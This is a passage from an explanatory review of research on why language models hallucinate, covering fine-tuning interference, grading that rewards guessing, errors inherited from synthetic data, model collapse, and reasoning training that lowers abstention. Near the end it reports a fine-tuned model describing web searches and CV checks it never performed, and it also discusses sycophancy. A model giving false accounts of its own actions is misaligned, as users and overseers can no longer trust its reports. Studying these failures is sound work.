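Developers acted on the findings anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the instruction-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. The best training set in the study consisted of facts that PaLM 2-S got right for some prompts and wrong for others, rather than only the most familiar facts.

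### Interference between similar names

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman (who worked on both studies) and colleagues offer another explanation for the forgetting. They repeated the experiment on two Qwen models and a Llama model, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts.

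They considered three causes: a learned habit of answering, a shortage of storage, and interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs the representations of similar old ones. To tell these causes apart, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. A habit of answering or a shortage of storage should do about the same damage with either kind of name.

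Teaching the model a million invented places lowered its accuracy on real ones by 39 points when the invented names resembled real names. When the names were random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points for any number of facts from a thousand to a million. Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two pieces for random ones, and taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

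| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Assembled from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a store that pairs a representation of each subject with an answer. A training step that links Bergadena to Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount proportional to

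overlap = k(Bergadena) · k(Milan),

where k is the representation of each place. If enough such steps accumulate, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". A random identifier overlaps less with Milan, so the same step does less damage.

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap. The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly by how much forgetting they cause, but the amounts it predicts from the similarities in the table don't match the results. A million random identifiers would have at least 20 times the accumulated overlap of 10,000 realistic names, yet they caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and the similarities in the table may not be the ones that matter for memory.

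Their remedy, self-distillation, doesn't depend on the formula. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy. They then add the new facts while penalising the model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities:

loss = error on the training answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy.

With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts and lost about 2 points on the old ones instead of 15. Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. A simpler option, if a developer doesn't need the new facts, is to train only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This taught the model the format but almost none of the unknown facts, and the model forgot little.

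The problem also occurs in a milder form with ordinary synthetic data. Alpaca is a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and a judge model chose the self-distilled model's responses slightly more often.

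### How to tell a habit from interference

Kaplan and colleagues make a strong case that interference, not a habit, causes the forgetting. But they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their test set contains no questions that the model could never answer, and Schulman's argument is mainly about those.

The two explanations can therefore both be true. Interference makes the model lose facts it had, which lowers the share of correct answers. The conditional hallucination rate rises if the model has also learned a habit of answering, because it then abstains less when it lacks a fact. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two effects.

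Some of the older evidence is now ambiguous. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted the harm to unrelated types of question as a sign of a general habit, but the names of places and companies may overlap too, which could cause interference. The coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 on those questions, compared with −8.3 on the types in the training data. Interference would be expected to have a smaller effect on unrelated questions, but the benefit of known facts shrank by a similar proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. That could make a model give a wrong name without making it more willing to guess.

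A better test would start with a model that abstains on a good share of the questions it can't answer. Researchers would teach it new facts both with and without self-distillation, which prevents most of the interference. They would then count abstentions on questions the model couldn't answer either before or after the training. If abstentions fell even when the model kept its old facts, that would be evidence that it had learned a habit of answering without knowing. The frozen copy used for self-distillation would have to be made before the abstaining model saw any new question-and-answer data. Otherwise, the penalty would preserve a habit the model had already picked up.

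### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could undo a habit of guessing, and OpenAI argues that standard tests discourage developers from doing so. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score of a guess is

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × k.

| Penalty for an error (k) | Expected score of the guess | Score for abstaining |
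|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |

Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 200 points if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses none, but it loses about 600 if an error also loses one point. In general, if an error loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right raises the expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A test meant to elicit answers only from models that are at least 75% sure should therefore deduct three points for an error.

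Even a tiny penalty for errors can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but on OpenAI's figures the newer model scores higher once the penalty per error exceeds about 0.04 points.

OpenAI argues that tests contribute to hallucinations indirectly. Pretrained models already guess before anyone grades them, but developers then choose models and training methods by their test scores. OpenAI therefore wants the main benchmarks rescored, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence alongside hundreds that reward guessing. gpt-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, because it abstains more and guesses less, yet OpenAI released it while the old scoring was still standard. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after OpenAI's paper, includes an index that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct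 one, but it is still a separate test of the kind OpenAI considers insufficient.

Penalties help only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than answering correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to assess each question separately.

The same incentive applies to the choice of training data. None of the eight tests that Abdin and colleagues averaged to compare data mixtures for phi-4 gives credit for abstaining. If one mixture had taught the model to guess more, the extra guessing would not have lowered its average score and might have raised it.

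### Corpora in which every question has an answer

Much synthetic text consists of questions with confident answers, so Schulman's argument seems to apply to it directly. How far it applies should depend on where the answer comes from. An algebra exercise contains everything the student needs, so learning to answer it doesn't require guessing at facts. The risk is greater when a teacher writes a factual question and answer from a passage and the developer trains the student on them without the passage. As in Gao's argument, the teacher has seen something that the student hasn't. If the developer kept the passage before the question, the student could learn to find the answer there instead of guessing.

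According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect when they fine-tuned a student model on text from a pretrained model and on text from a version that could retrieve documents. The text written with retrieval made the student less factual, although the documents should have made that text more accurate. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the retrieved facts were new to the student.

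All of these tests involve fine-tuning. They show that students copy a teacher's confident style, that learning unknown facts can damage known ones, and that examples of "I don't know" reduce guessing. None of them shows that pretraining on synthetic questions and answers makes a model guess more often. That is a plausible inference, but pretraining differs in ways that could weaken the effect. The model is still learning most of its facts, and a corpus that states a fact in many wordings may teach the fact along with the answer. New facts may also do less damage to older ones if the older ones keep reappearing in the training text. Because of these differences, the harm Gekhman and colleagues saw after 10 passes doesn't establish that phi-4's 14 passes over its synthetic data were harmful.

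A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same passages and questions. Every question would have an answer in one corpus, but in the other, the response to some questions that the passages don't resolve would be "I don't know". The SYNTH pretraining corpus includes refusals, but a comparison would also need a version without them. If the habit of answering without knowing begins in pretraining, the two models should recall about the same number of facts but abstain at different rates, and that difference should persist after identical post-training.

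## Factual errors inherited from the generating model

Generated text contains false statements, and a student model can learn them as facts. Missing facts and a habit of answering when unsure can also cause errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

If a teacher model writes that a minor composer came from Graz when she came from Linz, training on that sentence makes the student model more likely to produce "Graz" after her name. If the developer has the teacher turn the passage into an exercise, a dialogue and a quiz, all three may repeat the mistake. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models recall a fact better when the training data states it in several wordings, and the same is presumably true of a falsehood. Errors about famous people probably do less harm because the student also trains on many correct statements about them.

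In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn false statements this way. They trained six open models by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer also reinforced any false statement in the reasoning before it. In their illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after placing the mountain in Arizona. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, they found a false statement in 27% to 55% of the reasoning sentences, depending on the model and the questions.

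They turned false statements from the reasoning into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the model chose the false option as training went on:

memorization score = average recall after the training step − recall just before it.

The score averaged 4.83 points for false statements in rewarded answers and 0.17 points for those the models made about questions outside the training set. Models learned statements they had retracted later in their reasoning about as well as statements they had not retracted. After being rewarded for a falsehood, they were also 7.2% less likely, on average, to abstain on it.

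The models generated these errors themselves, and a model may learn its own errors more easily than those of a separate teacher. The multiple-choice scores also don't measure how often a model would state the falsehoods unprompted, although the falsehoods did become more probable as direct answers. Still, the experiment suggests a risk in distilled reasoning traces, because a developer who keeps a trace for its correct final answer also keeps any false statements in it.

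### Why arithmetic is easier to check than history

A program can test code or redo a sum, but checking where a composer was born requires a source, and a minor composer may have only one or two. Atmakuru and Goyal could check statements about the stories against the stories themselves, but for TriviaQA they had to retrieve web pages. A second model is a weaker check because it may have learned the same error from similar text.

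Without a source to check against, developers can use a majority vote among the teacher's answers. For some of phi-4's question sets, Abdin and colleagues treated the most common answer as correct when selecting generated solutions. If that answer is wrong, this method discards the correct solutions and keeps incorrect ones.

Suppose that a question has only two plausible answers and the teacher gives nine independent responses. If each response has probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

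P = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k responses are right. For p = 0.7, P is 90.1%, so voting removes about two thirds of the errors. For p = 0.4, P is only 26.7%, and voting makes the answers worse. With 99 responses instead of nine, it would fall to about 2%. More votes give a better estimate of the answer the teacher favours, which in this case is false.

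The result depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If the teacher is right 40% of the time but every wrong response is different, the right answer needs only two of the nine votes to win, and it does so about 93% of the time. Errors in a long calculation often differ in this way, because a model may drop a sign in one attempt and miscopy a digit in another. A false belief about a birthplace tends to produce the same city each time. But a model can also misread a word problem the same way on every attempt.

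Abdin and colleagues also discarded questions on which all the responses agreed or none did. This would not catch a false answer that won by six votes to three, because a correct answer can win by the same margin.

### How many errors generated text contains

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) gives error rates for a method that generates new documents by learning how existing ones relate to each other, with no human filtering of false content. A model judged 10,000 documents from each run and found at least one factual error in 15.1% of them at the 200-billion-token scale and 8.7% at the trillion-token scale. About a third of the documents in each run were opinions or concerned things that nobody could verify. Among the rest, the rates were 23% and 13%. The judge could be wrong, but the drop suggests that more source material makes the generated text more accurate.

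*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method in which a model writes about the relations between the people, places and other entities in a small set of source documents. *It's All Training* criticises the method because the generator can add claims that are absent from the source, and says that such errors pass to the student model. It supports this with citations but does not include a comparison against a model trained on EntiGraph text.

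EntiGraph's developers acknowledge that GPT-4 Turbo, which generated their synthetic text, may invent relations. They read a few of the source books, checked a subset of the text generated from them, and found no false statements. In the later *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), they report labelling 150 random sentences by hand and consider the text highly factual. In both accounts, they warn that the model might invent more when working from harder sources, such as research papers.

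These checks are reassuring about simple stories but too small to rule out a large number of errors in a large corpus. Even if all 150 sentences were correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence. In a corpus of 334 million tokens, with 20 tokens to a sentence, that would be more than 300,000 false sentences. The developers generated a corpus of that size with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. As the corpus grew, students still improved at the same rate, but from a lower starting point. More errors could explain the lower scores, but so could less varied or less informative text.

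### Evidence from separate teachers

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared student models trained on a teacher model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students hallucinated more and reproduced translations from the original data word for word 3.4% more often, even though they had never seen that data directly. A hallucination in translation is output that the source sentence doesn't support, so this result shows that students inherit a teacher's faults, but not that they inherit its factual errors. Some of the inheritance was useful, since the students smoothed over noise in the lowest-quality training examples.

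*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that student models answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. Hallucination was a recurring failure, mostly on questions that required recall. The paper attributes it to overconfidence that the teacher acquired in reinforcement learning and passed on to the student. This resembles the habit of answering that Schulman describes more than the copying of a particular false fact.

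Neither study measures how many of a teacher's factual errors a student repeats. Researchers could measure this by comparing the two models' wrong answers to the same questions. If the student gave the teacher's wrong answers more often than an unrelated model of similar accuracy did, that would suggest it had inherited them. Testing the student before and after training on the teacher's text would help rule out errors that both models had learned from the web.

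Errors inherited from GPT-4o, its teacher model, are unlikely to be the main cause of phi-4's weak factual recall. GPT-4o scored 39.4 on SimpleQA, far above even the 6.8 that a commenter reported for phi-4 before post-training. When GPT-4o answers a question correctly and phi-4 doesn't, phi-4 is more likely to have missed the fact in training than to have copied a false one.

### Model collapse

Errors and omissions can accumulate if developers train each new model on the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and the output becomes narrower over successive generations.

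Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of 30,000 words, and a model that has learned the word frequencies perfectly generates another 30,000. The probability that the word is missing from the new corpus is

(1 − 1/30,000)^30,000 ≈ 37%.

A word that appeared ten times has a less than 0.01% chance of disappearing in one round of generation. Once a word has disappeared, later models that train only on generated text can't recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) similarly finds that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus.

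Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words in simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on model output, the corpus retained 20% of its rare words. It retained 49% when 10% of each new corpus was fresh human text, and 75% when 30% was. A calculation based only on word frequencies predicted these figures almost exactly.

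Filtering for plausible text made the loss of rare words worse. Le used OPT-125m, a small pretrained model, to produce extra text in each generation and kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. A model can assign a rare fact as low a probability as an error, so this kind of filter may remove both.

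### Accuracy and fluency across generations

To test for false statements as well as lost rare words, Le also invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about them. In each generation, 30% of the text contained the current facts and the previous model wrote the rest. When nobody moved, models restarted from the original pretrained weights named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained entirely on fresh text.

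In another version of Le's test, each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations. Models that also inherited their predecessor's weights then named an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% when all the text was fresh. A student can therefore copy its teacher perfectly and still be wrong, because the fact changed after the teacher learned it. The test always took the most probable city as the answer, so it can't show whether a model would have abstained.

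Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tracked accuracy and fluency separately. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations, and tested it on five MMLU subjects. They report that accuracy falls first, while the answers remain well formed, and that the model produces gibberish only later. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, with 25% synthetic text, the model chose the right answer with a probability of 0.999 at the start. By the sixth generation it chose a wrong one with a probability of 0.936, still in a fluent sentence.

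The study is a useful illustration but weak evidence. It used one small model and had no comparison run trained only on human text, so repeated fine-tuning could have caused some of the decline. Its figures are also inconsistent. All the runs supposedly began with the same unmodified model, yet that model answers the Spanish question correctly in two runs and wrongly in the third.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) made the missing comparison in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models over several generations, training each generation either on the previous generation's answers or on the original human-written ones. Each question came with a medical passage. The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model changed between the first and last of four generations.

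| | Trained on model answers | Trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases and chemicals named in the answer that appear in the passage | −24 points | +9 points |
| Agreement with the reference answer on diseases (F1) | −13 points | +1 point |
| Length of answer | +18 words | −5 words |

The answers grew longer and less closely tied to the passage without becoming more repetitive. Bhandari and Lingthep caution that this doesn't establish a hallucination rate, because a disease that the passage doesn't mention may still be relevant. The measure can also miss errors, since an answer can include a made-up relation between two diseases that the passage does mention. They ran each condition only twice, though the results moved in the same direction both times.

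### Keeping organic data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) responded to the warnings about collapse by arguing that developers need not discard the original data. According to Le, they found that collapse does not occur if each generation adds synthetic text to the existing data instead of replacing it. Le's word-prediction models likewise kept all their rare words when every earlier corpus stayed in the training data, although the models still got somewhat worse at predicting human text.

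Theoretical work broadly supports this reply. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved for a statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable when training only on synthetic data, but avoidable if the synthetic share stays below a limit. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* adds that gradually reducing the share of real data fails in the long run. However, *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* shows that a model can in theory avoid collapse by filtering its output by its own confidence. This seems less promising for false beliefs, because a teacher model may be confident in them. Le's experiments also suggest that plausibility filters can backfire in practice.

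Keeping organic data in the training mix protects against omissions better than against errors. The student can still learn rare facts that the teacher left out, because they appear in the original pages. But any false statement in the synthetic text is also in the mix, and the student can avoid learning it only if other text contradicts it often enough.

In recursive training, each model learns only from the previous model's output, so losses compound. If each copy preserves 90% of the rare facts, one copy loses 10% of them and ten successive copies lose 65%. Phi-4 and similar models are a different case. GPT-4o helped write phi-4's training data, but no long line of successors was then trained on phi-4's output alone. Phi-4's developers also chose human-written seeds, checked some of the synthetic data and kept web pages in the final mixture.

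A single generation can still do harm. When Le repeatedly trained OPT-125m on its own output, 75% of the rare words remained after the first generation and 59% after the tenth, so more than half of the loss occurred in the first. A false statement can also pass from teacher to student in one generation. Collapse experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much harm one round of curated synthetic data does, and developers have to measure the data's omissions and errors directly.

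## Reasoning training as the cause instead of synthetic data

The explanations so far concern the training text, which leaves out facts, contains confident answers and passes on errors. A rival explanation is that models become less factually reliable because developers train them to reach an answer to every hard problem, whether people or models wrote the data. Models trained on synthetic data would then hallucinate more mainly because they also receive heavy training in reasoning.

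Reasoning training teaches a model to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers either fine-tune the model on worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, or use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the program rewards only correct answers, the model gains nothing by abstaining. Suppose it attempts a problem eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong answers and two answers of "I don't know". The right answer earns one point and the others earn nothing, so the average is 1/8. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with that average. The right answer is 7/8 above it, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" answers are all 1/8 below it, so training discourages both equally. This reward changes the model directly, whereas benchmarks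 that reward guessing affect which models developers choose.

If the rival explanation is correct, abstention should fall even when people wrote all the problems and no teacher model wrote the solutions.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One test was PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The table compares their results with those of o1, an earlier reasoning model. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the error share, as in its later work.

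| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. Its explanation for o3 was that the model makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The PersonQA results fit this explanation, as o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. Of the 29 additional percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were wrong ones. Of the questions o1 did not answer correctly, it answered 30% wrongly and abstained on the rest. At that rate, o3's greater knowledge would have reduced its wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, so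 the whole increase in errors came from abstaining less.

But o1 is also a reasoning model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so this isn't a comparison of models with and without reasoning training. The models may also differ in their pretraining, and OpenAI said it needed more research to understand the cause. The test is also hard to assess. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and he wasn't sure the result deserved dozens of headlines.

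### Fewer refusals after mathematics training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of reasoning training more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

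They then tested the models on unsolvable problems. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the model has to find it from the average of the rest. The original problem said that the integers started with 1. The test version left that out, so many answers were possible, but a trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. In some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80% relative to its starting level, which was already fairly low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems called UMWP before training and 8% after.

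Shi and colleagues repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, rewarding only refusals on those. The table shows the results after the ordinary and the modified training. SelfAware here consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
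| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP above its original 30%. The smallest model hardly changed, and it refused most unanswerable problems only once the share reached 30%.

A short calculation helps explain why the share matters. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems, and p the model's chance of solving a problem if it has an answer. When the model can't tell which kind of problem it faces,

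expected reward for refusing = u

expected reward for answering = (1 − u) × p.

If u is the share of training problems that are unanswerable and p is the model's chance of solving a problem that does have an answer, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering when p is less than u/(1 − u). With no unanswerable problems, this never happens. With 10%, it happens when p is below about 11%, and with 50%, it happens on every problem the model isn't certain to solve. Accuracy on ordinary problems did fall when half the training problems were unanswerable, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

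The reward doesn't directly teach a model to admit ignorance, though. Refusing a problem that has an answer earns no reward, just like answering it wrongly. Even a model that recognised answerable questions perfectly would do best to guess at every one of them, and every question in SimpleQA has an answer. The SelfAware results don't settle this, because a model that refused all factual questions would score 100%. All five tests of answerable questions were mathematics tests, so it is unknown how many factual questions the models would still have answered.

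The added problems were also synthetic. OpenAI's o3-mini made them by altering ordinary problems, and about 87% of the samples the researchers checked had been altered correctly. As with phi-4's refusal training, the synthetic data reduced guessing, even though some of it was faulty.

### Invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in agents, models that can call external tools such as a search engine. They chose 296 tools and had a model write requests that need them, such as asking for the current time in Park Forest Village. In one test, the tested model had no tools. In the other, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. It could not complete the requests in either test, so the right response was to say so. Another model judged whether it had instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant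 one.

| | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from R1 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
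| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

To check whether the models were just overusing what they had learned about tools, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, which involve no tools. As the model's mathematics improved, both rates of tool hallucination rose steadily. Its representations of mathematics problems barely changed, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its representations of tool requests changed more, with similarity falling below 0.75 in the early and middle layers.

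The two runs that trained the model to use tools had the same data and reward and differed only in whether the model had to reason first. Hallucination rose much more in the run with reasoning, which suggests that reasoning matters. But that model also improved far more on the training task, from 0.22 to 0.45, compared with 0.28 for the model trained to call tools directly. Some of the difference could therefore come from more successful training rather than from reasoning itself. The test with an irrelevant tool is also somewhat unfair to reasoning models, because their prompt told them to think and then call a function, an instruction that the test with no tools did not include.

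Yin and colleagues claim a causal relationship in the abstract of the version published at a conference in July 2026, but in another version they claim only an association. The mathematics run supports a causal claim about the training as a whole, because they measured the same model before and after training. It doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the other effects of reinforcement learning.

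The reasoning model's hallucination was hard to remove. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced the hallucination rate in the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but its score on the tool task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise. Others lack necessary information, such as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

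Two reasoning models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They also did worse on mathematics and science questions with essential context removed, even though reasoning training concentrates on those subjects. With more tokens for reasoning, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics set and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

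Part of the failure occurs when the model turns its reasoning into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers, which were often definite anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

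The Tülu 3 models give the best evidence about the stages of training, because their developers released a version after each one. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, reduced it. Under the rival explanation, this is the stage that would increase hallucination. A Llama model judged whether each answer was an abstention and agreed with people 88% of the time, so the grading is imperfect.

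### Factual recall under different methods

Less abstention doesn't necessarily mean worse recall. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 12 reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, each with that of a related model that doesn't use long reasoning. Some developers had fine-tuned their reasoning models on reasoning traces and then used reinforcement learning, while others had used only one method. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

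| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | Distillation only | −3.3 | −16.0 |
| R1-Distill Llama 70B | Distillation only | −5.0 | +1.1 |
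| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | −2.6 | +1.7 |

All four models trained with both methods improved on both tests. Averaged over the two tests, accuracy fell for all five distilled models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

Yao and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the models' uncertainty and their accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The models trained with only one method were less well calibrated. The researchers also trained probes to read uncertainty from the models' internal states and found that some of this information had been lost. In models trained with both methods, the probes became more accurate. Without a reliable signal of its own uncertainty, it is harder for a model to reconsider an answer or abstain when it should.

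Yao and colleagues also describe two faults in the reasoning. A model may repeat the same mistaken idea in different words, or it may give a final answer that doesn't match its reasoning. Models trained only with reinforcement learning showed both faults, so their large losses on TriviaQA may partly reflect failures to state facts they still store. Yao and colleagues also found that how much training had changed the parameters could not explain the losses, which is evidence against simple forgetting.

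Differences in baselines complicate the comparison between methods. Three of the four models trained with both methods were compared with instruction-tuned baselines, one of which was the same model with thinking turned off. The fourth, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was compared with a pretrained model, as were the models in the other two groups. Ordinary post-training can itself lower SimpleQA scores, as it did for phi-4, so an instruction-tuned baseline may be easier to beat. GLM-4-Z1-32B improved only slightly on its pretrained baseline.

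The study also treats lower accuracy as more hallucination without counting abstentions. It presents DeepSeek-R1's higher SimpleQA score and o3's higher hallucination rate as conflicting, but o3's SimpleQA accuracy also rose, from 47% to 49%. R1 could have given both more correct answers and more false ones by abstaining less often. The improvement in models trained with both methods is therefore evidence that they recall more facts, but not that they make fewer false statements.

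### Evidence that the losses are limited

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024), one of the earliest studies of distilled reasoning, found little loss of recall in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 10,750 mathematics examples. The examples were about 5,000 selected solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 models, plus Chinese translations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10.58% | 10.41% |
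| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08% | 45.76% |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.08% | 62.65% |
| ChineseFactEval, misleading questions | 89.70% | 92.65% |

The change on SimpleQA is about seven questions. The last row measures resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claim. In one example, a user says that the Pearl River is China's second-longest river and asks what local people call it. The original model noted the mistake but then answered as if the claim were true, while the fine-tuned model correctly switched to the Yellow River.

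The longer reasoning had mixed effects on factual questions. The original model said Argentina had won the World Cup twice, while the fine-tuned model went through the tournaments one by one and correctly answered three. But when asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the fine-tuned model gave the same wrong name as the original model. It also described visiting the IEEE website and checking a CV and an announcement, although it had no access to the web. Huang and colleagues blame such fabricated searches for much of the failure to improve. They reported only accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the model abstained less.

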